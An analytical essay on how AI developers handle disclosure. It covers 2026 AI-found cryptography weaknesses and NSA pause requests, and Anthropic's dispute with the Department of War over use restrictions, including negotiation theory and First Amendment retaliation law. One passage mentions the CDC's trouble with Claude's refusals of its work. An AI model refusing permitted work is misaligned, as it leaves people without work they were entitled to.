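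An AI developer could face a similar order to supply a model without some safeguard. If it had already published the sentence "no government has a version of our model without this safeguard," it would have to delete the sentence once it became untrue, and attentive readers would notice. Readers could infer nothing from the developer's silence if it had never published the sentence. A government might argue that the deletion reveals the order, so a developer would need legal advice before relying on this method.

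### The cryptography findings of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies made discoveries whose details were dangerous, and they decided what to publish according to the danger. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found using the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected a system in use, and Anthropic described both in detail. On November 30 it published four papers on another theoretical attack, a quantum algorithm that targets the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards for encryption and signatures that are meant to withstand quantum computers.

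The companies kept other discoveries private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told two federal agencies that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics that could help break encryption. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of War's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. These conversations had been going on since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

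The NSA responded by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to a December 3 *New York Times* report relayed in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). In mid-November, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff not to use the company's AI for mathematics that might undermine encryption, because success could "melt the internet." A Reuters report, reprinted in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added that Google had nearly halted such research in November and that Anthropic had been holding off since October.

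All these accounts of the request rely on unnamed sources, and VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Still, several news organizations reached similar conclusions about the request, so the agency very probably did ask for some restraint, though the exact terms are less certain.

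The public first heard about the private discoveries on December 2, in two official notices. The NSA called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies jointly said that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, The Rupture Brief reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay in *The world is not ending* (2026), and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged.

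On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) tried to clear this up in a joint statement. They said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the federal standards agency. Both companies supported the government's call to adopt those standards faster and said they would move their own systems to them in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. They were also strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

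The companies said openly that they were withholding their methods and the exact timeline of their discoveries. They also left out which algorithms were affected, how much computing power an attack would take, and whether the NSA had asked them to pause. The four sorting questions lead to different answers for these omissions. Withholding the methods was clearly right, because their details are dangerous. The names of the algorithms are harder to judge, because system owners could use them to set priorities, while attackers could use them to choose a target. An exact timeline might show a rival how quickly a model of a given size can find such flaws, but it would also show how long the government and the companies kept the public waiting.

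The NSA's request to pause is the hardest omission to justify on grounds of danger, because knowing about it would not help anyone break a cipher. The NSA may have classified the request, in which case cleared employees could not discuss it, or the companies may have found it awkward. Anthropic and OpenAI candidly wrote that they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when," but readers still cannot tell which omissions the companies chose themselves.

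Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, had argued the day before against slowing discoveries, which the reported request combined with caution in disclosing them. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomed caution in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, since defenders may need time to respond. But she wrote that cryptographers trust a system because capable people have tried for years to break it and failed, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in confidence in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

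The two companies cited her in their statement, which was as close as they came to objecting to a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a softer line the next day. He said on a podcast that it was right for the government to decide who sees such work and when, according to Geo News. The two positions are compatible, since someone can accept the government's authority and still think the government is using it badly.

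### An earlier bargain over cryptography papers

The NSA has made more modest requests for restraint before. In the late 1970s, university researchers began to publish work on cryptography, which the agency had regarded as its own field. Its director, Bobby Ray Inman, publicly warned of the danger and sought a way to see papers in advance. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send their papers to the NSA before publication and could refuse any changes it requested. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraints would harm research. The government had placed a secrecy order on one of his inventions in 1978 and then withdrawn it.

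The older arrangement covered only publication, so researchers were still free to do the work. It was also public, and anyone could read its terms and Davida's objections to them. The reported 2026 request covered the research itself, and neither the NSA nor the companies announced it. Refusing was probably also harder in 2026, because AI companies depend on the government's goodwill for much more than contracts, while a professor who refused the NSA in 1981 risked little. According to VandeHei, the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models after NSA scrutiny, a process he compares to "a secret regulatory regime." Anthropic also knew that another part of the same Department had designated it a supply chain risk.

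Reuters reports that the NSA is considering stricter rules that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and give the agency a first look at any significant findings. A clearance would impose a lifelong duty of secrecy, so researchers who now withhold their methods by choice could lose the right to publish them. Work done for the NSA could also become eligible for classification, even if a company began it alone. One source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers might be barred from seeing their own results.

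### Whether publishing a limit helps an adversary

Publishing a limit helps an enemy if the enemy did not already know about it and can exploit it before anyone fixes the weakness. Restrictions on use rarely meet these conditions. An enemy who reads that Claude is not allowed to run fully autonomous weapons learns nothing about how to defeat Claude. The enemy also learns little about what US forces will do, since the Department has other suppliers.

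Technical limits can reveal more, depending on how they are worded. If a developer says "Our model marks 14 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as military," a buyer learns to keep a person in charge of the decision, while an enemy learns only that the system makes mistakes, which any competent enemy already assumes. Adding "It does so when the sun is low and the vehicle has a roof rack" would show an enemy how to provoke an attack on civilians, so that detail belongs with the people who operate or repair the system. Some statements are harder to classify. A developer that reports its test conditions as "daytime, without jamming" has hinted that jamming might work, though an enemy would surely have tried that anyway.

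The argument that disclosure helps adversaries is strongest when a developer announces a dangerous ability. A rival who hears that an AI model has found flaws in current encryption learns that the flaws exist and that a model can find them, which may be the most useful part of the discovery. The December 5 statement narrowed the search further by locating the flaws in the mathematics and ruling out the post-quantum standards. It may also have shown thieves where to look. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work.

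On the other hand, thousands of organizations can't be persuaded to replace their encryption early unless they are told why. Secrecy may also not last long enough to protect them. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones, and said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause. If the American companies made their discoveries in the summer or autumn, a Chinese laboratory working on the same problems might match them by early 2027, before the two companies finish moving their own systems and long before most other organizations do. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The 2027 estimate supports his view, but it is rough, because a general gap between models may not hold for one specialized task.

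Vague warnings also do harm, as the fall in bitcoin showed. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner authorized a payment, and the joint statement did not say whether that mathematics was affected. But the companies couldn't easily have reassured bitcoin's owners, because if they cleared the safe algorithms one at a time, readers would soon identify the unsafe one by elimination. According to Faisal, two people had already told the *Financial Times* that RSA-2048, which protects websites and online banking, was not compromised. Each such leak leaves fewer algorithms that could be the unsafe one. A company has to decide at the outset whether to name every affected algorithm or none, and then keep to that decision.

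A developer can more easily defend withholding a method if it says for how long. Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly give the maker 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. Replacing the internet's encryption will take much longer, so a fixed date would be risky. The companies could instead have promised to publish their methods once certain critical systems had moved to the new standards, or once someone else had published the same attack. Their statement contains no such condition, so outsiders cannot know when, or whether, they will be able to check the findings.

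## Deciding whether to state a limit publicly or negotiate in private

A developer that knows which facts it may publish can still choose to raise them only with its customer. A private objection is easy to make and to soften later, while a public one reaches employees, rivals and legislators and is embarrassing to withdraw. Anthropic negotiated privately with the Department of War for several months before it refused in public, so the dispute provides some evidence about both approaches.

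### From private talks to a public refusal

The two sides had a good relationship in the summer of 2025. The Department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In August the General Services Administration, which buys for other federal agencies, agreed to make Claude Gov available to all three branches of government. The use restrictions were in force throughout. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department did not see them as a security risk at the time.

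The dispute began in the autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Department's platform for commercial AI models. The Department told Anthropic to drop every use restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, keeping only the restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Few people outside the talks knew how much it had conceded. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, by the military blogger CDR Salamander (2026), transcribes a podcast interview in which Michael later dwelt on the "25 pages of restrictions" he had found in the original contracts.

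From December 4 Michael and Amodei traded arguments and draft contract language by email. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it preferred one. The emails stayed courteous, but the two sides disagree about what they said in person. A defense official said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* that Michael had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile, and that Amodei had answered that the Department could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to allow missile defense. Michael repeated the story on the podcast, this time with a Chinese hypersonic missile and two minutes to stop it, and said that 20 people had heard the answer. A short written note of the meeting, approved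 by both sides, would have prevented months of argument.

The Department was the first to commit itself publicly. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services, so Michael could no longer grant an exception without contradicting the secretary. Later that month Amodei published a long essay on the risks of AI that called for "bright red lines" against abuses within democracies, including in surveillance and autonomous weapons. He returned to the subject in a *New York Times* interview on February 12. Unnamed people were also describing the negotiations to reporters, and by mid-February the talks were no longer private in practice. Michael and Amodei both complained about the "noise" in their emails, and Amodei objected to public remarks by senior officials.

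On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses." Otherwise, the Department would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, Hegseth might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that Claude was essential to it.

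Anthropic published its refusal on February 26, though it could have accepted the clause, refused by email or let the deadline pass. In the statement, Amodei named the two exceptions and both threats, wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree, and promised to help with a smooth transition to another supplier. The Department had offered new wording, but Anthropic said it came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will," according to the Internet Governance Project, a technology policy research group.

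At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He did not use the Defense Production Act. Lawfare, a national security law publication, reported that the administration had apparently dropped that threat in favor of the designation.

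The formal designation, dated March 3, reached Anthropic on March 4. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* that the email became public only in the summer, when a court released the correspondence. The same day that Michael sent it, the news site The Information published an internal message in which Amodei had accused OpenAI and the Department of "straight up lies." The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologized for the message's tone and described the recent talks as productive. Anthropic sued on March 9.

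### What the refusal cost

Most figures for Anthropic's losses come from Anthropic, which was asking judges to stop the government's measures and so had a reason to stress the harm.

| Loss | Size | Who supplied the figure | What is known since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Department | Up to $200 million over two years | Court record | The Department canceled its contracts |
| Revenue from defense contractors and related clients | 50 to 100 percent | Anthropic's forecast if every measure stood | A court suspended the measures on March 26, though a separate designation stayed in force |
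| Total revenue in 2026 | "Multiple billions of dollars" | The same forecast | The same |
| Customers' confidence | More than 100 worried business customers | Anthropic | One partner switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration |
| Classified work | About 90 percent moved to rivals by September | Michael, according to Vincent | He expected the rest to move by the end of that month |

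The forecast of billions in losses and Amodei's March 5 statement that the vast majority of customers were unaffected described different measures. The Department's formal letter covered only the use of Claude in military contracts, whereas Hegseth's post banned all business between Anthropic and any military contractor. The larger losses would have followed if companies had obeyed the post. Anthropic also could not expect to get the money back by winning in court. In April the federal appeals court in Washington called the financial harm irreparable for that reason, according to the order reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy, but it still declined to suspend the designation.

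Anthropic told the district court that it forecast a loss of "multiple billions." Even two billion would be ten times the full value of its agreement with the Department, so most of the financial danger came from the reprisals rather than from losing the contract. Nobody knows how much of the forecast would have come true, because the court blocked the harshest measures within a month.

The loss of influence is harder to measure. Michael said the move away from Claude had "been great," and that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had a clear interest in saying so, but if he is even partly right, a commander deciding how much to trust a model will now be using a competitor's, and Anthropic will have no part in that decision.

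### What Anthropic gained

The clearest gain was support from people with no stake in the company. The appeals court's opinion in the Washington case lists 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and several trade associations. After Anthropic lost there in September, 17 former officials from both parties urged the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors," according to an October article by Vincent.

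Many of the supporters behind these briefs were defending something narrower than Anthropic's two restrictions, so the briefs are a poor measure of support for the restrictions themselves. The government's reprisals probably won Anthropic more allies than the restrictions did. A trade association, for example, can worry about the government blacklisting its members without having any view on autonomous weapons. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, told the Inquirer that the solution was to cancel the contract, and that going further was, in substance, "a whole other layer of escalation."

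The government also resumed dealings with Anthropic, at least in part. On April 7 the company announced a project to use its new Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. It had already briefed senior officials, and it later gave government partners access. On April 17 Amodei had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" discussions at the White House. News reports around then said that NASA and the Department's own NSA were beginning to use the model. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by June federal agencies were eager for Mythos, but the White House had given them no guidance on using it.

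Mythos's unusual skill at cybersecurity explains this cooperation better than the public refusal does. Officials wanted the model despite the quarrel. A developer whose product is easy to replace should not expect the same treatment.

### How a public commitment can help a negotiator

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can sometimes gain by giving up the freedom to retreat. For example, a union leader who has publicly declared that the members will never accept less than a 5 percent raise would face serious consequences for settling at 3 percent. If the employer knows this, it may offer 5 percent. The commitment works only if the other side learns of it in time and can still give way.

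The political scientist James Fearon applied a similar idea to international crises in 1994. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down suffers an "audience cost," such as lost votes. This cost grows as a crisis goes on in public, and the side whose cost grows faster is less likely to retreat. If neither side yields early, backing down can become too damaging for both. The evidence is mixed. In survey experiments that Michael Tomz published in 2007, Americans thought less of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who had stayed out of the crisis. But in 2012 the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs had decided them.

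An AI company's audience is largely its staff, customers and investors. Researchers who joined Anthropic because of its stance on safety can easily find work elsewhere, and would notice a retreat. The example below uses invented figures to show how publicity can change what a developer and an agency decide.

| | Cost of giving way | Cost of a fight | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, in private | 100 | 150 | Give way |
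| Agency, in private | 80 | 120 | Give way |
| Developer, after a public refusal | 200 | 150 | Fight |
| Agency, after its own public demand | 140 | 120 | Fight |

In private, each side would rather give way than fight, so the winner is whichever side convinces the other that it won't move. After a public refusal, the developer would lose 200 by giving way, instead of 100. The agency can see that the developer will now hold out, so it should concede and lose 80 rather than fight and lose 120. But if the agency has also made a public demand, it would lose 140 by conceding, so both sides fight, and each loses more than it would have by giving way in private.

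The Anthropic dispute looks more like the second outcome. By the time Amodei refused publicly, Hegseth's order on contract language was seven weeks old, and the president's authority was soon at stake too. To influence the Department by committing himself first, Amodei needed to name the two restrictions publicly in the autumn, before Hegseth signed the order. Even that might not have worked, because an administration that objects to suppliers setting conditions could have taken an early announcement as a challenge.

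Publicity is also useful when it doesn't change the other side's mind. On the day of Amodei's refusal, the Department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. In response to questions from *The Washington Post*, a senior official confirmed that a human would remain involved in every decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement binds the Department as a contract would, but members of Congress can quote them at hearings, and journalists can compare them with what the Department does later.

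A developer may be able to speak only before it signs. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* considers the suggestion that Anthropic should have accepted the clause and gone to court if the government ever requested something illegal. The post argues that any such request would probably be so highly classified that the company could not mention it, let alone challenge it. This is a strong argument for going public about surveillance in particular, since the people being watched would not know about it either.

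### What employees and rival companies did

Employees at other companies can support a position only if they know about it. Within days, staff at Google and OpenAI were signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided," that asked the leaders of both companies to keep refusing the Department's demands on mass domestic surveillance and on killing without human oversight. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic style red lines* reported an early count of 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. The total had passed 450 when Engadget published *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, and *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) put it close to 900 by March 10.

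A company that expects its rival to sign has a reason to sign first, because it will lose the contract by refusing, without preventing the use it objects to. If both refuse, the Department has to bargain or settle for a weaker model. Employees can't promise that their companies will refuse, but they can make it harder for an executive to sign alone.

More than 100 Google AI employees wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two red lines. Dean and more than 30 other Google and OpenAI employees then filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacities. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's deal with the Department and said the two lines "deserved more deliberation than they got."

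Their employers did not refuse. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted "all lawful purposes" for classified work. On the evening of February 26, OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the company shared Anthropic's red lines but that he wanted a deal, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). He hoped to write the limits into a contract that otherwise allowed any lawful use. OpenAI reached an agreement within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. OpenAI maintains that its terms protect the red lines, but Nolan wrote that it had seemingly accepted what Anthropic rejected. Google later joined OpenAI as a supplier to the Department's classified networks.

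Others therefore endorsed Anthropic's principle without also refusing to sell. Anthropic's stand may even have helped OpenAI, because the Department had just banned its main supplier, needed a replacement quickly, and so had more reason to agree to conditions. The military also found other suppliers after Google employees objected in 2018 to Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. Their protest contributed to Google's decision not to renew the work, and Amazon and Microsoft took it over. A developer that speaks out mainly to stop a use, and not just to keep its own product out of it, needs rivals or legislators to act as well.

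### How publicity can backfire

Public statements can turn a disagreement about wording into a test of strength in which even a small concession would look like defeat. Michael accused Amodei on X of having a "God-complex." Then, in a post on February 27, Hegseth said that the Department's position "has never wavered and will never waver" and called his decision final.

It is less clear that publicity caused the reprisals. The district court found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record before the dispute became public, and it noted that the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement. The government's lawyers answered that a silent refusal would have led to the same assessment. The two courts disagree about this, and the answer matters a great deal to Anthropic's free speech claim. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's statement and tied it to the refusal itself,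 so Anthropic would very probably have lost its contracts either way. Publicity more likely affected how far the government went, including the insults and the attempted ban on all business with military contractors.

The private talks also survived the public quarrel better than the theory predicts. Michael was still sending contract drafts five days after Hegseth's "final" decision. Nobody outside the talks knows whether those drafts kept both restrictions, or whether the leak of Amodei's internal message ended the chance of a deal. The message had little to do with autonomous weapons or surveillance, and it gave officials an easy reason to be angry. A developer that takes a dispute public should expect its internal messages and private emails to become public too, and should write them with that in mind.

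A company that campaigns against a policy while selling to the government can also seem to be pressuring elected officials. Altman hinted at this criticism when he said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Amodei's public statement named no party or politician, but his internal message claimed that the administration disfavored Anthropic for not supporting Trump, and people who already suspected a political motive could then quote him.

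Finally, a supplier that leaves can no longer advise officials. According to Axios, OpenAI wanted researchers with security clearances to track how the Department used its models and warn officials about risks. Such researchers might prevent more harm than any public statement. But the value of staying depends on what the supplier can see and whether officials listen. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, and the Department had not accepted its offer of joint research on the reliability of autonomous weapons. Anthropic therefore gave up less influence than one might expect of the first AI company on classified networks.

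### Whether a supplier should have a say at all

The most serious objection to Anthropic's conduct is that it was undemocratic. Hegseth wrote that the company's true aim was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." In his view, those decisions belong to the president and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives." Dario Amodei, unlike a president who uses AI badly, can't be voted out. A company that disagrees with the law on surveillance can ask Congress to change it, like anyone else, but it should not write the change into a contract and then rally the public against officials who refuse to sign.

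Officials also make a practical argument. Michael compared Claude to the aircraft that Boeing and Lockheed sell to the military without saying where it may fly them. CDR Salamander recalled planning operations in Kabul, where each allied country restricted what its troops could do. A district might contain 2,500 soldiers, of whom only 100 could join a combat mission. If every AI supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, a commander might have to plan around similar restrictions in software. Another supplier's values could also be very different from Anthropic's, and people who approve of a refusal to help with surveillance may not approve of a refusal to help defend an ally.

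The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, extends the argument to companies that have made themselves important. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, writes that Anthropic wants to be treated as the future of American power "right up until American power asks something of it." On this view, once a company is "materially intertwined" with national security, the government may treat its conditions as a danger in themselves. The institute argues that the ability to withhold or alter a critical technology creates operational risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage.

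The usual reply is that a veto stops other people from acting, whereas Anthropic only declined to provide its own product for two purposes. The Department could buy from someone else, as both Anthropic and the judge in California agreed. Astral Codex Ten adds that the restrictions were in the contract from the start. The Pentagon could reasonably have refused to sign, but it signed and then used threats to demand different terms. If the country really needs an unwilling company's help, the Defense Production Act may offer a lawful way to compel it, although experts disagree about whether the act would apply. Astral Codex Ten concedes that using the act would look authoritarian and attract criticism, and argues that the system should make officials face those consequences.

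This reply is convincing when the customer has alternatives, but less so once the customer depends on the system. Claude was the first model on the Department's classified networks, and Michael said the Department depended on that one supplier. According to the Internet Governance Project, the military used Claude in its attack on Iran less than 24 hours after Trump banned it. Such a customer can't change suppliers immediately, so a refusal can work much like a veto until the switch is finished. The appeals court in Washington gave weight to this problem, saying that a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing operation had left the Department uncertain whether the model would perform as needed.

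Embedding a system creates duties for its supplier, but probably not a duty to drop its restrictions. The Department's dependence made it vulnerable to a sudden withdrawal or new conditions in the middle of a war, but Anthropic threatened neither. The two restrictions were old, Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to the operation in question, and he offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during a transition. The dependence was also temporary. By September, after about six months, the Department had moved most of its classified work elsewhere, and Michael himself called reliance on a single model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic." The objection would be much stronger against a supplier that kept its limits vague and announced them only once the military could not do without its system.

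The aircraft comparison also has a weakness. Boeing doesn't tell the Air Force where to fly, but it publishes the conditions in which a plane is unsafe, and nobody calls that a veto. Anthropic's reliability claim about weapons is similar. The democratic argument has more force against its objection to mass surveillance, which isn't a claim about when the product is unsafe. But that argument is mainly about who decides, and it gives a company no reason to keep quiet. Voters can hold officials to account for surveillance only if they know that officials want the power to conduct it.

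### When each course makes sense

Private negotiation works best when the disagreement is about facts or wording and the customer has not yet taken a public position. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's trouble with Claude's refusals was such a case, as a press statement would only have annoyed people who wanted the same result. A developer should also start in private if it isn't sure what the customer intends, because officials who say they have no plans for a certain use may accept a clause that excludes it.

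Going public makes more sense if the limit protects people who are not part of the negotiation, if secrecy will prevent the developer from speaking later, and if rivals face the same demand and have not yet agreed to it. The developer must also be able to survive losing the customer. Anthropic could, because it was a large company with a model that the government soon wanted. A start-up that earns most of its money from one agency might close within months of making the same decision, and an official who knows this will not take its public commitment very seriously.

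By these tests, Anthropic had a good case for going public about surveillance. Its case was weaker on autonomous weapons, where the Department could have checked the claim about reliability and the two sides could have agreed on a standard for lifting the restriction. But after the January order and the ultimatum of February 24, Anthropic had little chance left to resolve either issue in private.

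A developer can get some of the benefits of both courses by publishing its few firm restrictions before it signs a contract, while the customer can still easily choose another supplier and no official will lose face. It can then negotiate privately about how the restrictions apply to particular missions, and keep a written record that both sides approve. If the customer later demands that it drop a restriction, the developer can refuse and point out that it published the restriction before signing. Officials would find it harder to say the refusal took them by surprise, and employees and investors would have known about the risk from the start.

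## How far US courts protect a developer that speaks out

The First Amendment forbids the government to punish a developer for announcing a red line, because the announcement is speech. But refusing to give up that red line is a business decision, and an agency may respond by buying from another company. When officials punish a developer that has done both, a judge has to decide what they were punishing. Two courts considered this question for Anthropic within a month of each other and disagreed.

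### The retaliation test

In US constitutional law, retaliation is government punishment of someone because of protected speech. In Anthropic's suit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the court applied a four-step test. The company had to prove the first three steps, and the government had to prove the fourth.

1. The company did something that the Constitution protects, such as criticizing a government policy.
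2. The government responded in a way that would "chill a person of ordinary firmness," or discourage a reasonably determined person from speaking again.
3. The speech was a substantial motive for the response, though not necessarily the only one.
4. The government would have done the same thing without the speech. If it proves this, it wins despite the other three steps.

The last step comes from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). A school board had declined to rehire a teacher who told a radio station about a dress code for staff, but who had also made obscene gestures at students. The Supreme Court did not want speaking out to make him harder to dismiss than a colleague who had behaved as badly but stayed quiet. For the same reason, a developer can't shield itself from the consequences of a refusal by announcing it. But the government has to show that it would have acted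 anyway, not just that it could have. Suppose a developer delivers late, its chief executive criticizes the agency in a newspaper, and the agency cancels the contract. The agency would probably win if it cancels every contract that runs as late, and lose if it had always tolerated such delays.

Judges give the government more leeway to penalize speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board had dismissed a teacher for a letter to a newspaper that criticized how the board raised and spent money. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in speaking on a public matter against the board's interest in running its schools efficiently, and ruled for him. *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) extended this balancing to contractors. Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county and often criticized its commissioners, who ended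 his contract. The Court held that the Constitution protected him from losing the contract for his criticism, but that judges should give some weight to the county's needs as a customer.

Under the ordinary test, an agency can't justify punishing a company for its speech by showing that the speech was inconvenient, but under the balancing test it sometimes can, if the speech disrupted the agency's work badly enough. The balancing test also protects only speech on matters of public concern, so it doesn't protect a supplier that complains about an unpaid invoice.

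### Judge Lin's ruling in California

In her order of August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that three measures were unlawful retaliation: President Trump's order to every federal agency, Hegseth's ban on business between Anthropic and military contractors, and the formal designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a 2010 law on the security of sensitive military computer systems.

The government's lawyers argued that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue" because the two sides were negotiating a contract. Lin thought Anthropic's statements went far beyond bargaining over one contract, because the company was arguing about how far the government should go in using AI. She pointed to *Janus* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a public employees' union's bargaining as speech on matters of great public concern. The Court had also rejected the idea that officials can avoid the First Amendment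 by going after a critic's business relationships, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Lin counted both the company's public and private explanations as protected speech, whether its reasons were practical or moral. By her reasoning, the First Amendment protects a developer that says a model is too unreliable for a weapon as much as one that objects to the weapon on moral grounds.

On the second step, the government did not dispute that its measures would deter an ordinary company. Lin cited two outside briefs. In one, trade associations for government contractors described canceled contracts, frozen partnerships and members unsure which rules applied to products that already contained work done with Claude. Those members feared similar treatment without any prior "findings or process." In the other, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would "chill open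 deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology and how others might misuse it.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. It came from Anthropic's supporters, who mostly described fears, and the passages Lin quoted name nobody who had kept quiet. The government noted that Anthropic "continues to speak freely," and staff at Google and OpenAI had also kept speaking. But people frightened into silence rarely file briefs, and the test doesn't require examples of them because it concerns how an ordinary person would react. Few companies have the means to fight the government as Anthropic did. Comparing the limits that the Department's AI suppliers published before and after February 2026 would give better evidence.

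At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether officials would violate the First Amendment if they ended a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president. The lawyer would not say yes or no, which gave suppliers little reassurance.

### The Michael memorandum

The Department's entire written justification for the § 3252 designation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, dated Monday, March 2, one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic when he wrote it.

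Michael described a risk that grew in stages. It rose when Anthropic insisted on terms that restricted the Department more than the law does, and again when the company, by his account, asked for a role in approving operations. He wrote that Anthropic then used the negotiations for its "own public relations" and behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press." Finally, an executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Michael complained that the company had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and cited Amodei's public statements as a reason for distrust.

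Lin treated these passages as direct evidence of motive. She read them as stating Michael's principal reason, which is debatable because the contract terms come first in his account. But the third step requires only that the speech was a substantial motive, and a memorandum that lists press coverage among the grounds for a security finding is strong evidence that it was.

Lin also relied on Trump's and Hegseth's accusations that Anthropic was trying to "strong-arm" the Department. Since the private emails were polite and Anthropic had offered to help the Department change suppliers, she concluded that the phrase referred to public pressure. This inference is less convincing, because officials who believe that a supplier should not set conditions might call even a polite refusal strong-arming, and Trump's post complained specifically that Anthropic wanted the Department to obey its terms of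 service.

At the last and hardest step, the government argued that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. Lin gave two answers. First, the government's lawyers had said the Department feared secret changes to future models whatever the contract said, so by their own account signing would not have removed the risk. Second, the Department had tolerated the restrictions for two years while clearing Anthropic for classified work and praising it.

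Neither answer is decisive. Hegseth's ultimatum gave Anthropic the option of signing, which suggests that signing would have averted the measures, whatever the lawyers argued later. The two years of tolerance are better evidence, but the Department changed its policy on AI contracts in January. Lin's conclusion is strongest for the broadest measures. An agency that only wanted a supplier without restrictions did not need to stop the Department of Energy from using Claude, or to forbid a military contractor from buying it for its own accounts department.

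### Why the security rationale failed

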